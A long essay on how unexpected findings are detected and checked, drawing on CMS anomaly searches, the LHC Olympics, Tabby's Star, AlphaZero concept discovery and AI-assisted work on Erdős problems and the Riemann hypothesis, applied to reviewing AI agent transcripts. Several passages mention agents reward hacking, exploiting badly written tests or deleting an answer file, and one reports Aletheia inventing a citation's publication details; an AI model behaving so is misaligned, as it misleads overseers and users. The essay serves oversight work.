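With labelled examples, the best possible way to rank events would be by the likelihood ratio L(x) = p_S(x) / p_B(x), which is how many times more probable the measurements are for signal than for background. No other ranking catches more signal for the same number of false alarms. Without labels nobody can learn L directly. But anyone can train a classifier to guess which sample an event came from, and an ideal classifier of that kind ranks events by R(x) = p₁(x) / p₂(x). Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by p_B(x) gives

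R = (f₁L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂)

The slope of R with respect to L is

dR/dL = (f₁ − f₂) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂)²

which is always positive because f₁ is larger than f₂. So R goes up whenever L goes up, and the two put the events in the same order. A classifier that has only learned to tell the samples apart has also learned to rank events by how signal-like they are, and nobody had to know f₁ or f₂ to train it.

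But the differences in R can be very small. If 2% of the first sample and 1% of the second are signal, an event with L = 50 gets R ≈ 1.33, while an event with L = 1 gets exactly 1. A 50-fold difference in L becomes a difference of about a third in R, and the classifier needs a great many events to learn it reliably. Metodiev and colleagues note that their proof holds exactly only with unlimited data. If the two shares are equal, R is 1 for every event and the classifier can learn only noise.

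The proof also requires the signal to look the same in both samples, and the background too. Otherwise the classifier may learn some irrelevant difference. This matters when comparing groups of agent runs, since the groups can differ in their tasks, tools or writing style.

CMS has used the idea on stored data from 2016 to 2018. A new particle that decays into two jets would add events around one combined mass, so events in a narrow range of masses can serve as the first sample and events on either side as the second. Vami describes this method and four others, two of which also build on classification without labels. The team used each method to select the 1% most anomalous events, then looked for a bump in the distribution of their masses. They found no excess as large as three standard deviations at any mass with any of the methods.

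The team tested the methods by adding simulated signals to simulated data. All five did better than a search that ignored the structure of the jets, but worse than a search designed for the particular signal. Filtering for the wrong structure can evidently be worse than not filtering. A filter for jets with two prongs helped with a two-pronged signal, but did markedly worse than no filter when the signal had three prongs.

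One of the methods, an autoencoder, would have flagged events with very high masses just because they are rare. CMS therefore set a separate threshold for each mass, so that an event had to be unusual among events of similar mass. Very long transcripts would probably be flagged for the same reason, and reviewers could correct for this by comparing them with other long transcripts.

CMS also tested the approach on a real, known particle, the top quark. Without any labels, a classifier picked it out from a sample of jets. The team then shuffled one measurement at a time to see which ones the anomaly score depended on most. The results pointed to jets with a mass of about 173 GeV (a unit physicists use for mass), three prongs and a bottom quark, which correctly describes the top quark. A reviewer with a group of flagged transcripts needs a similar description, because they can't tell from a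 score alone what the agents did.

### The LHC Olympics

Known particles make an easy test because the people running it already know the answer. Teams in the LHC Olympics didn't have that advantage. Kasieczka and colleagues gave them three "black boxes", each with about a million simulated events, and asked whether each box contained a new particle and, if so, what its properties were. The teams could first practise on a separate set with labelled signals, and they submitted their answers for each box before the organisers revealed its contents.

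| Black box | Contents | Blind answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 signal events from a particle of 3.8 TeV (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV) | 4 of 9 gave roughly the right mass |
| 2 | No signal | 4 of 5 reported a new particle, at 4.2 to 5 TeV |
| 3 | 3,200 signal events from a particle of 4.2 TeV that decayed in two ways | None of 5 found it |

The first box was the easiest, because its signal had the same form as the practice signal. Four answers were roughly correct, but only one team also got the particle's other properties right. In another entry, a person searching by hand picked out a bump that a setting in the simulation software had created. One of the four roughly correct answers came from an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled practice signals, and its author suspected that it had not captured the real signal at all.

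The results for the empty box are more worrying. Only one method gave the correct result, that the box contained no such particle. The false particles all appeared at high masses, where there are few events and a small random cluster can look like a pattern.

In the third box, the organisers had split the signal between two types of decay, so that a team that found only one would not see a significant excess. Four of the five methods reported a signal that wasn't there, and the fifth reported none. An exploit that agents carry out in two different ways could escape detection for the same reason if reviewers counted each version separately.

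After the organisers revealed the contents of box 1, several teams submitted new or improved results, and three methods that had missed the particle now came closer to its mass. The improvements may well have been real. But a team that knows the answer can keep adjusting its method until the answer comes out, perhaps without meaning to, so these later results are much weaker evidence than the blind ones. (The competition dates from 2020 and used a handful of entries per box, so the exact success rates say little about current methods.)

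### The star that Kepler's software was not looking for

From 2009 to 2013, NASA's Kepler telescope measured the brightness of more than 150,000 stars, mostly at half-hour intervals. A planet that passes in front of its star dims it slightly on every orbit, and Kepler's software searched for these regular dips in brightness. Meanwhile, the Planet Hunters website showed volunteers 30-day stretches of the same measurements and asked them to mark possible planets. The site also had a discussion board, Talk, where volunteers could post anything that puzzled them.

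The first months of data included a star catalogued as KIC 8462852, which had dimmed by half a per cent for four days. PBS's *How Citizen Scientists Discovered the Strangest Star in the Galaxy* reports that one volunteer called the dip a "bizarre peak" and a "giant transit" (a transit is the passage of a planet in front of its star). Daryll LaCourse, who had classified tens of thousands of these brightness curves, noticed that the dip was lopsided, unlike the symmetrical dip a planet causes.

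The volunteers kept discussing the star as Kepler released more data, and its behaviour became much stranger. Boyajian, LaCourse and colleagues (2015), in *Planet Hunters X. KIC 8462852*, describe a 16% dip in March 2011 and a cluster of dips in early 2013, the deepest of them 21%. The share of a star's light that a round object blocks is roughly the square of the ratio of the object's radius to the star's. To cause a 21% dip, the object would need a radius 46% of the star's, or about 70% of the Sun's, far too large for a planet. The dips also followed no regular schedule.

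LaCourse and other regulars on Talk emailed Tabetha Boyajian, an astronomer at Yale who was the project's contact for volunteers. At first she thought the data were faulty. In LSU's *Tabby's Star*, she recalls that she would have dismissed the star if experienced volunteers she knew personally had not persuaded her to look more closely. Her team then ruled out the ordinary explanations by comparing the raw and corrected measurements, looking for the same dips in neighbouring stars, checking the times of cosmic-ray hits and asking Kepler's own scientists about the quality of the data. The dips were real, and the team thought the most likely cause was a swarm of comet fragments. Their paper appeared more than three years after the volunteers first noticed the star.

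Boyajian told Scientific American that the star KIC 8462852 "wouldn't have been picked up by a computer algorithm" (*Computers Would Never Have Found "Alien Superstructure" Star*). That is true of the algorithms astronomers were using, but her team's later work suggests that a simple rule could have flagged the star for people to check. Once they knew about it, they searched all of Kepler's data for any dip deeper than 10% that lasted at least five measurements in a row. The search returned more than a thousand targets, mostly pairs of stars that eclipse each other, stars with large dark spots, or faults in the data. *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV* (2015) confirms that KIC 8462852 was on the list. The team checked the light curves by eye and found nothing else like it.

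So a computer could have put the star on a list of a thousand candidates if someone had told it to look for deep dips of any shape, but a person would still have had to recognize it. That search would also have missed the half-per-cent dip that first prompted the volunteers to discuss the star.

The volunteers noticed something odd, whereas 20 of 24 radiologists missed a gorilla. One likely reason is that the volunteers were looking for dips, and this was a dip. It caught their attention as a possible planet, then turned out not to fit one. They might have missed something that looked nothing like a planet, and nobody knows how many such oddities they did miss. The Talk board also mattered, because it gave people somewhere to put an observation that fitted none of the expected answers. The least reliable step was the one from the board to the specialists, which depended on Boyajian trusting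 particular volunteers. A transcript reviewer whose form offers only "exploit" and "no exploit" has no equivalent of the board.

### What reviewers of transcripts can copy

CMS's zero-bias sample is probably the easiest practice to adopt. The physicists use it to train their filters, set thresholds and check the filters for bias. Reviewers could use a random sample of unfiltered transcripts in the same ways, and also to estimate roughly how much a filter misses. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 100,000 runs, and 200 of those contain a particular behaviour. Reviewers then read 300 of the unflagged runs at random and find three more cases. That is 1%, which suggests about 990 missed cases among the 99,000 unflagged runs and a recall of about 17%. With just three cases the estimate is rough, and the true number of missed cases could be anywhere from about 200, which would still be half of all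 cases, to about 2,900.

Such a sample is too small to catch very rare behaviour, but it can reveal common behaviour that an anomaly filter does not flag. Reviewers should also draw a new sample regularly, because agents change between versions, just as particle beams change over time.

A laboratory can usually store all its transcripts, which is a great advantage over collisions. If a filter turns out to be bad, somebody can run a better one over the same records, as Boyajian's team did with Kepler's. This requires keeping the unflagged runs.

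The Olympics also show the value of fixing an analysis before looking at the result. For transcripts, this means writing down what counts as a case, and which groups to compare, before opening the data that will decide the question. Reviewers can still browse. The volunteers found their star by browsing, which a strict plan would have ruled out. A practical compromise is to explore one half of the runs freely, write a precise rule for whatever turns up, and then count cases in the other half. Kasieczka and colleagues similarly suggest that a targeted search in independent LHC data could test an anomaly.

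Finally, anyone who searches in many places has to correct for the number of places. If each of N independent places has a chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for reading runs at random.

The largest bump in the CMS search of stored data was 2.9 standard deviations high. At a single mass chosen in advance, background alone would produce a bump that large about once in 540 tries. But CMS used five methods and scanned many masses. If that amounted to 100 independent searches (a made-up number, since the methods overlap), the chance of at least one such bump would be 17%, so a bump that size would not be strong evidence of a new particle. Physicists call this increased chance of a false alarm the *look-elsewhere effect*. A simple correction is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of searches. To keep the overall risk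 of a false alarm at 5% over 100 searches, each search can have a risk of at most 0.05%.

Real but weak signals become harder to confirm as the search widens. A reviewer who compares two agents on 500 kinds of behaviour should expect about 25 differences to pass the usual 5% test by chance, and a strict correction for this may remove some true differences as well as false ones. Testing only the most promising differences on new runs avoids much of this loss, because the correction then has to cover fewer tests.

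The correction applies to claims about frequency. Physicists almost never declare a discovery from a single collision, because ordinary processes could have produced it. But a single transcript can be conclusive. If it shows an agent deleting the file of correct answers, that proves the deletion happened, however many other transcripts the reviewer searched.

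## AlphaZero's chess ideas: filtering for what is new and can be taught

A new strategy, unlike a deleted answer file, can be hard to understand even for an expert who has the whole record. Chess players regularly have this problem, because the best programs play far better than any human and their moves come without explanations.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for ideas that a chess program uses and human players do not. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters. They were inspired by a famous move in Go, the 37th that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. People noticed that move because they were watching the match. The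 team wanted a method that would find such ideas without relying on chance.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses these numbers to explore a tree of moves and replies, spending most of its time on the branches that look best. A path through the tree is called a *line*.

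Grandmasters understand most of AlphaZero's moves. To find positions that required more advanced ideas, the team compared two versions of the program that were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by strength. At that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The team kept the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves.

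### Finding a direction that separates two lines

For each position, the search tree contains the line that AlphaZero preferred and others that it rated lower or explored less. The team assumed that the network represents whatever made the preferred line better as a direction in its internal activity. This is a strong assumption, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) gives it some support by showing that simple models can predict many human chess concepts from the network's activity, even though the network was trained without human games.

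A layer of the network consists of units, and its state is a list of numbers, one per unit. Let z_t⁺ be that list after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ the list after t moves of the worse line. The team looked for a vector v that

minimizes ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T

Here T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Keeping that sum small pushes most entries to exactly zero, so the resulting vector is *sparse*, meaning it uses only a few units. The optimization problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

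As written, the formula also allows the useless answer v = 0. Requiring a minimum gap, say 1, rules that out. For example, if a layer has three units, with activity (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the preferred line and (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) in the worse one, then v = (2, 0, 0) gives a gap of 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1 and uses only the first unit.

For plans that are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the team reversed the inequality. They also added worse lines that branched off from the preferred line at later moves, each of which added a constraint on v. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

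The main layer the team studied has 16,384 units. With that many, some direction will nearly always separate a handful of lines, whether or not it represents a chess idea. Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or worked in only one position, so the team had to filter them.

### Can a weaker player learn it?

The first filter tests whether an idea is *teachable*. The team searched for other positions in which the same vector separates the preferred line from a worse one. These positions, called *prototypes*, are examples of the idea, and the team split them randomly into a training set and a test set.

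The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero from partway through training. It had to play reasonable chess without knowing the idea, so the team took the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then adjusted the student to reduce

Σ KL(π_t(x), π_s(x))

where the sum runs over the training prototypes x. π_t and π_s are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each move, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Afterwards the team counted how often student and teacher chose the same move in the test prototypes.

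Any lessons from a much stronger player might help, so the team trained a comparison group of students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students who had studied an idea's prototypes did better than this group on new examples of the idea. In 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. They also improved more than the comparison group on random positions. This slightly weakens the claim that each vector isolates one idea, because it suggests that the prototypes are partly just good general teaching material.

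This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, which the paper attributes to the rule for choosing the student. A random sample of the rejects, like the zero-bias events at CMS, would help show how many good ideas the filter discarded.

### New compared with what?

The second filter compares each idea with a record of human play. The team recorded the same network's activity on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games. In layer 19, the grandmasters' positions spanned 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's spanned 8,269, about 5% more. In layer 23, which produces the move probabilities, the figures were 6,544 and 6,771. Schut and colleagues treated these counts as a rough proxy for the number of ideas in the games, and they searched these two layers for new ideas.

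They then extracted the main directions from each set of games, u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ and so on for the humans and u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ and so on for AlphaZero. An idea's novelty score is

min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

where both sums run from i = 1 to k. The first term is the error that remains after the best possible attempt to rebuild v from k human directions, and the second is the same for AlphaZero's. If the errors are 0.30 and 0.22, the score is 0.08, and v fits AlphaZero's games better. Using every available direction would have favoured AlphaZero, which has more of them, so the team gave both sides the same number. They kept an idea only if its score was positive for every k they tried.

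The second filter removed 27.1% of the candidates that passed the first. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

This score is useful because it defines "new" relative to a specific sample of human games, so anyone who thinks the sample is too narrow can add games and recalculate. But grandmasters may know ideas that they don't play because the consequences are too hard to work out at the board, and the score could count these as new. The score is also only a difference, so a vector that neither set of games can rebuild well would pass as long as AlphaZero's games did slightly better.

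### A pawn that moves one square

One of the ideas that passed the filters appears in a position that takes little chess knowledge to follow. White has to bring a bishop into play. A grandmaster in the study put it on the square e3, a natural choice that follows the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre.

AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play in both cases, except that the pawn is on h6.

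That pawn used to shelter the square where Black's king will soon stand. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This looks like a bad trade, because a queen is usually counted as 9 points and those two pieces together as 6. Players normally sacrifice a queen for something immediate, such as checkmate, but here White goes on improving the position of the other pieces. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

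Provoking a weakness and giving up a queen are both old ideas, but Schut and colleagues regard the combination as new. In another example of the same idea, White gives up a pawn directly in front of its own king to open the position. It isn't obvious what the two examples have in common. The vector groups the positions together but contains no description of what they share, and the team admit that their own description of the idea may not capture all of it.

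### Four grandmasters

The concepts had no names, so the team taught them with examples, as chess coaches do. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess website Lichess, the four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous.

Each player received three or four ideas, different from the other players' ideas, and normally four puzzles per idea in each phase. In the first phase, they chose a move in each puzzle and wrote down their thinking. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same ideas. The paper's total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player appears to include the first set twice. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared an idea. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

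| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, which would be correct if the score were 7 of 16. The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". After seeing the solution, one player said the idea was "hard to spot".

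All four improved, but the numbers are small. Results got better on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If the ten changes had been coin flips, eight or more would have been improvements about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The mix of rises and falls across the 13 ideas implies a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero.

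A more serious weakness is that the experiment had no control group. The players may have learned the particular ideas, or they may have learned that these puzzles tend to have strange answers and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that top players already look for unobvious moves routinely. Scores could also have risen because the players had practised the format, or because the second set of puzzles was easier, since four puzzles are too few for random assignment to even out the difficulty. The team had used a comparison group for their neural-network students, and a similar one for people would not have been hard to arrange. Each player studied only a few of the 13 ideas, so the final test could have included puzzles on ideas that only the other players had studied. If scores had risen just as much on those puzzles, it would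 have suggested that the lessons had not taught the particular ideas.

The Lichess post raises a different doubt, arguing that strong players often know an idea and see that it might apply, but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. In the bishop puzzle, a player could understand why the pawn is wanted on h6 and still not see that the queen sacrifice works. Such oversights may well explain many of the failures in the first phase, which weakens the claim that AlphaZero has chess knowledge that people lack. They explain the improvement less well, because players don't become much better at calculating by studying a dozen solutions.

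Other evidence also makes it fairly plausible that people can learn from superhuman programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites 2023 research showing that human Go players have improved since such programs appeared, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. But those players had years to learn, and nobody had filtered the ideas for them.

### Putting the ideas into words

Grandmasters can learn from unlabelled examples because they already see a great deal in a chess position, but most other readers will need a description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent new words for machine concepts because existing words stand for human concepts. Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had more success with existing words. They turned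 chess programs' strategies into written descriptions that helped both people and language models, although they found limits to descriptions made up purely of concepts. They also warn against using language models instead of people to judge whether a description works.

A description can sound convincing and still be wrong. Press and Golubev (2026) built a test for this in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They took 100 positions from master games and used a chess program to play on from the best move and from a weaker one. A language model saw four of the resulting positions for each move. It had to write rules, as short pieces of code, that were true of the positions that followed the best move and false of those that followed the weaker one.

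Each rule was then tested on 24 new positions: eight good, eight bad and eight near misses, which had followed the good line for a while before a weaker move lost the advantage. A rule's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one example, the rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separated good positions from bad, but it was also true of a near miss, so it had little to do with why the good positions were good.

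When asked directly, language models scored poorly. The best of eight averaged 17.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1%. Press and Golubev then had each model propose 100 rules, one at a time, and checked every rule against 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. They kept a rule if it was true at least slightly more often in winning positions and did not largely repeat a stronger rule. To explain a move, they picked the kept rules that fitted it best. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%, the highest of the eight, but most explanations still generalized poorly.

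Unlike the AlphaZero study, this method doesn't need access to a network's internal activity. But it doesn't filter for novelty, and many of the rules it found, such as having more pieces than the opponent, are already in beginners' chess books.

Fifteen titled players compared the explanations and preferred those from the new method in 60% of 232 choices, with a margin of error that includes 50%. When two of them judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. Experts also disagreed in a project on chess puzzles. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes networks that each produced a million positions, which the researchers checked automatically for novelty, a single solution and how counter-intuitive that solution was. A selection went into a booklet for three experts, and *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025) reports that even very strong experts often differed on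 how creative a puzzle was. One expert's judgement that something is new is therefore weak evidence, and reviewers who rely on such judgements should collect several.

The approach has had some success outside games. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examined a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. It found that the network relied mainly on fragment length, which previous studies of the disease had not used. In a separate group of 25 people, a simple model using only fragment lengths ranked a random patient above a random healthy person 78% of the time (uncertainty range 56% to 95%), compared with 50% for guessing. Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease, but the finding is simple enough to state in one sentence, so other laboratories can test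 it.

### What transcript reviewers would need

The AlphaZero method requires access to the network's internal activity. A company can record this for its own models, but an outside reviewer usually has only the text they produce. Even in chess, outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart.

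The method also depends on a clear score. AlphaZero's search supplies a better and a worse line for every position, while an agent's transcript normally shows only the path it took. Reviewers could pair a successful run with a failed run on the same task, or restart an agent several times from the middle of a run. Press and Golubev suggest using their method to explain why one long run succeeds and a similar one fails. But winning is the actual goal in chess, whereas an agent can get a high score by reward hacking. A weaker model could probably learn such a trick from a few examples, so it would pass the teachability filter as easily as a real insight would.

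Finally, chess has a huge move-by-move record of experts doing the same task, but few such records exist of people doing what agents do. A software project's history contains the finished changes, but not the commands and failed attempts that led to them. Reviewers could instead use transcripts that people have already read, or the runs of an earlier model, as the reference set. "New" would then mean new since the last review, which is often what a reviewer wants to know.

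Reviewers can use the grandmaster test without any of this. A reviewer who thinks they have found a new strategy can show a colleague four examples, then ask the colleague to pick out more from a mixed set that includes near misses. If the colleague can't, either the examples don't share a strategy or the reviewer has not yet worked out what it is.

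## AI searches in mathematics and biology: correct, new and important are different tests

If a colleague can pick out more examples of a strategy, that confirms the examples have something in common, but the strategy may already be known to others or may not matter. Researchers who use AI to search for proofs or unknown enzymes have to check novelty and importance separately. Computers can now check whether a proof is correct, but people still have to spend time finding out whether the result is already known and whether it is important.

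### 700 problems, four new answers

Paul Erdős left many unsolved mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom began collecting on a website, ErdosProblems.com, in 2023. "Open" on that site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and found none. A problem listed as open may therefore already have been solved.

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it and revises it. The team could not have graded 700 answers by hand, so they used Aletheia's built-in checker to select which ones people would see.

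| Test | Who applied it | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as open | Bloom's website | 700 |
| Possibly correct | Aletheia's checker | 212 |
| Clear enough to grade as right or wrong | Mathematicians | 200 |
| Technically correct | Mathematicians | 63 |
| Answers the question Erdős meant | Specialists on the team and outside experts | 13 |
| Not found in earlier publications | Specialists, outside experts and, later, the public | 4 |

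The human review had two stages. A group of mathematicians, most of whom did not specialise in the relevant fields, went through the 212 answers quickly, accepting that they would make some mistakes. They sent 27 to specialists within the team, who examined them closely and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new. The 63 technically correct answers were counted across all the graded answers, so at least 36 of them must have been dropped before the specialists saw them, presumably because they answered the wrong question.

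The search took a week. The paper, published in January 2026, credits 18 people with mathematical contributions. They graded 50 answers for each one that turned out to be new, and they were still revising the count in February. The last part of their work was the longest and hardest. They had to work out whether each solution addressed the intended problem and whether it had already been published.

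Aletheia's checker was not very precise. It had passed all 200 graded answers, but 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Nobody knows its recall, since measuring it would require grading answers the checker rejected. Even if the checker had removed every flawed answer and nothing else, people would still have had 63 correct answers to sort through, only four of them new, and the slowest part of the work would have remained.

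Even correctness was partly a matter of opinion. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051, which relied on "standard comparison theorems" at an important step without spelling them out. Four thought that was acceptable, and the fifth rejected the answer as too loose. They debated it without reaching agreement, and the team eventually published the proof from a different run.

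The four new answers are modest. Two each solve only one part of a multi-part problem, and a third follows immediately from published theorems. The team's experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of student exercises. The best was the answer to problem 1051, which mathematicians working with AI later extended into a paper on when certain infinite sums are irrational.

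The team followed the mathematician Terence Tao's advice to publish the failures along with the successes. Feng and colleagues point out that people who claim AI speeds up science usually count the cases where it saved time and leave out the hours spent on wrong answers and literature searches. A reader who saw only the four successes could not tell how much checking they had required.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

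Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers were mathematically empty because they solved a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.

Most of these misreadings came from ambiguous terms. "Convolution", for example, can refer to different operations, and "complete" has a strong and a weak sense. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation. The team could probably have avoided wasting expert time by adding the conventions to the instructions before the run. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had left something out, which made the problem too easy.

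The error in Problem 75 was harder to catch, because comparing the answer with the listed question would not have revealed it. The problem asks for an infinite graph (a network of points joined by lines) that needs ℵ₁ colours if no two joined points may share a colour, and whose finite parts satisfy a further condition. ℵ₁ is the smallest infinity larger than that of the whole numbers. Aletheia gave a correct and non-trivial solution. Outside experts then told the team that the question should also have required the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. The website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős omitted this requirement, although he stated it correctly elsewhere.

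An agent that exploits a badly written test to get full marks also meets the stated requirement but misses its purpose. Aletheia's misreadings, by contrast, were apparently unintentional. In both cases, the reviewer has to know what the person who set the task wanted, which a checker can't determine by comparing the output only with the written task.

### Correct answers that somebody already had

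Nine of the 13 answers to the intended questions had already been published. Aletheia found the published solution for five of these. It produced a proof for each of the other four, and people later discovered an earlier one.

Aletheia found a simple counterexample for problem 397. Another team then found the same one using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle. Somebody later noticed that the problem was nearly identical to a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The answer to problem 1089 was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know they had settled a question of Erdős's.

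Searching for a problem by name can miss a published answer, because the earlier author may have used other terms or proved something more general that includes the answer as a special case. Language models can help because they can match ideas expressed in different words. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten Erdős problems for which GPT-5 found published solutions that the Erdős Problems site had missed, and notes that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved. People still have to check the results of these searches. In its answer to Erdős problem 1105, Aletheia cited a real but unpublished paper and made up the publication details.

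The number of results considered new fell from nine to four as more people looked. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives an intermediate count of five, and the February version of the study gives four. Each reduction happened because a result was found in the earlier literature, not because a proof was wrong. One earlier paper is enough to show that a result isn't new, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, so Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper limit on novelty.

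The researchers say that mathematicians very rarely duplicate published results in this way. Their explanation is that the AI's solutions were so simple that they would have attracted no attention if people had found them. They suspect that mathematicians also found the four remaining answers years ago but thought them too minor to publish. If so, the problems stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

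The third kind of false find is a known argument that a model reproduces without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning for the four rediscoveries and ruled out direct copying of the published proofs during the run. But the model could have absorbed an argument in training and reproduced it without any sign in the transcript. A different DeepMind model solved a stronger version of problem 75 with essentially the argument of a 1982 paper, and the team could not tell from the logs whether it had derived the argument or reproduced it from training.

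A new result can also come from an old method. Kevin Barreto, a team member who had helped solve several other Erdős problems with GPT-5.2 Pro, stresses that those proofs closely follow earlier human arguments.

The AlphaZero team could measure novelty inside the network against a fixed collection of human games, but a mathematical result has to be new relative to everything published. For people who review agent transcripts, the relevant literature is much smaller and consists of earlier incident reports, published lists of exploits and colleagues' notes. Reviewers who search these before announcing a new exploit can avoid most mistaken claims of novelty, provided that their colleagues have kept notes.

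### What machine checking settles

AI systems quickly moved on from minor Erdős problems. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). All ten came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. By December, AI had helped solve many famous problems.

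The most famous conjecture is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which says that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Instead of a paper, he posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, as described in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026).

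The people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
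3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it, and two of these come with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The first and third criteria guard against the problem that made 50 of Aletheia's answers worthless. A Lean proof of a badly stated problem would still meet the second and fourth. The first depends on human judgement, but people can read the statement carefully because it is only a few lines long, plus the definitions it uses. They don't have to read the 17 million lines to know that the hypothesis is true.

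They do have to read some of them, or a good explanation, to learn why. At one minute a line, the original would take about 283,000 hours, or some 140 years of full-time work. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which they had also produced with Claude. At the same speed it would take about eight months. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed by computer that the short version proves exactly the same theorems, so the cut of more than 99% lost nothing that matters for correctness. A summary of an agent's transcript has no such test. (Sernau's group also made a "readable" edition, which is about 300,000 lines long. The shortest version of a proof is evidently not the easiest to follow.)

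Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the proof, with help from several AI models. The second draft, dated two days after the announcement, has 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims in the traditional language of number theory, but proves none of them outright. These gaps in the guide don't affect the proof, because the computer has checked the whole argument.

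The draft also includes a census of the published results that the Lean code uses. This is a sensible first step towards identifying what is new, since whatever remains after removing the known theorems must contain the new ideas, along with a lot of routine calculation. Nobody doubts that the result is new, because generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Which ideas in the proof are new is a separate question, and the Lean community says in its statement that it looks forward to mathematicians explaining them.

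### Results and understanding

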